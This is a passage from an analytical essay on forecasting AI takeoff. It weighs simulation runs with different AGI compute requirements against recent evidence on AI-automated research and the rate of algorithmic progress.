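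Other evidence distinguishes between AI assisting research and fully automating it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen (2026) concludes that it cannot yet do so, based on early evidence from a new test called InnovationEval. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) tracks several possible signs of faster research, including experiments, code changes and the use of AI agents relative to the cost of human labour, and describes the agents' performance as uneven. Spending on agents relative to spending on people is probably the nearest public equivalent to the model's share of automated tasks, but it is imperfect because an agent's cost may not reflect how much work it does.

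The prediction that AI would change research before other work has held up fairly well in direction. AI is changing work at AI companies while AI revenue is still tiny compared with the world's wages. Scientists in general also use AI more than most workers do. It is unknown how far ahead research is, and some of its apparent lead comes from faster deployment, since AI companies get their newest models first.

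### Which set of runs fits better

Judged only by dates, events fit the random runs with a median AGI training requirement of 1e31 2020-FLOP better than the main set, which has a median of 1e36. Strong investment came about ten years before the best-guess wake-up. One leading company already reports that AI has large effects on research, while the main set's median date for automating even 20% of AI research tasks is late 2036.

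But the requirement cannot be inferred from dates, because faster algorithmic progress would also make everything happen sooner. The table below starts with a training run of 1e27 FLOP in 2026 and applies six years of algorithmic progress at three rates. It uses Davidson's best-guess gap of four orders of magnitude for the higher requirement and assumes a gap of three for the lower one.

| Efficiency gain per year since 2020 | Effective compute, 2020-FLOP | AI's position if AGI needs 1e36 | AI's position if AGI needs 1e31 |
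|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3×, Davidson's past rate | 5e27 | Far below 1% of tasks | Between 1% and 20% |
| 3× | 7e29 | About 1% | Well past 20% |
| 10× | 1e33 | Past 20% | 100% |

The bottom right cell is wrong, since AI cannot yet do all cognitive work. Anyone who believes that algorithms have improved tenfold every year since 2020 therefore has to reject a requirement of 1e31. (That rate is probably too high for the whole period, because Ho's estimate describes recent progress.)

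With threefold progress, a requirement of 1e36 means that AI can now do about 1% of tasks, which looks reasonable given the revenue figures but very low given the acceleration at Anthropic. With the same progress, a requirement of 1e31 fits the acceleration much better, but it implies that firms could already add well over $10 trillion a year to world output if they reorganised. That much unused capability is possible only if adoption lags far behind what AI can do.

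The lower-requirement set therefore matches the pace of events better, but its median of 1e31 may still be wrong, because the original requirement combined with much faster algorithmic progress would produce similar observations. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a good measurement of how many tasks AI can do now and an estimate of algorithmic progress that applies to more than today's benchmarks.

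### Why the length of takeoff is still untested

Nobody can date the start of takeoff (the 20% mark), and the finish has not happened. A two-year error in dating the start would be longer than the 1.7-year median takeoff in the lower-requirement set and about two-thirds of the 2.9-year median in the main set.

A few more years of evidence would help only a little in telling the main runs from those with the lower requirement. Suppose AI passes the 20% mark at the end of 2026 and still cannot automate everything three years later. That happens in about half of the main runs and roughly 30% of the runs with the lower requirement, so seeing it would change the odds between the two sets by less than a factor of two. It would help even less in telling a three-year takeoff from a ten-year one driven by a wider gap.

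In the simulation's median results, algorithms start improving two to three times as fast as they did ten years before full automation only about two years before it. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress at Anthropic has also sped up two to three times. Matching the two seems to offer a quick way to date full automation, and would put it around the end of 2028. Cotra shows that a naive extrapolation, in which the acceleration compounds, gives superintelligence within a year.

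Both extrapolations apply one company's recent speed-up to the whole field, for which METR measured a speed-up of only 1.4. They also assume the acceleration will continue. The faster pace since October 2025 has lasted about a year, and Epoch AI traced an earlier acceleration to reasoning models, a new technique rather than automated research. If the cause of the current acceleration also runs out, progress could settle at a new steady pace. If AI is accelerating progress by doing a growing share of the research, the pace should keep rising while the number of researchers and the growth of training compute stay near their old trends. Anthropic holds much of the data that could show which is happening, but most of it is redacted.
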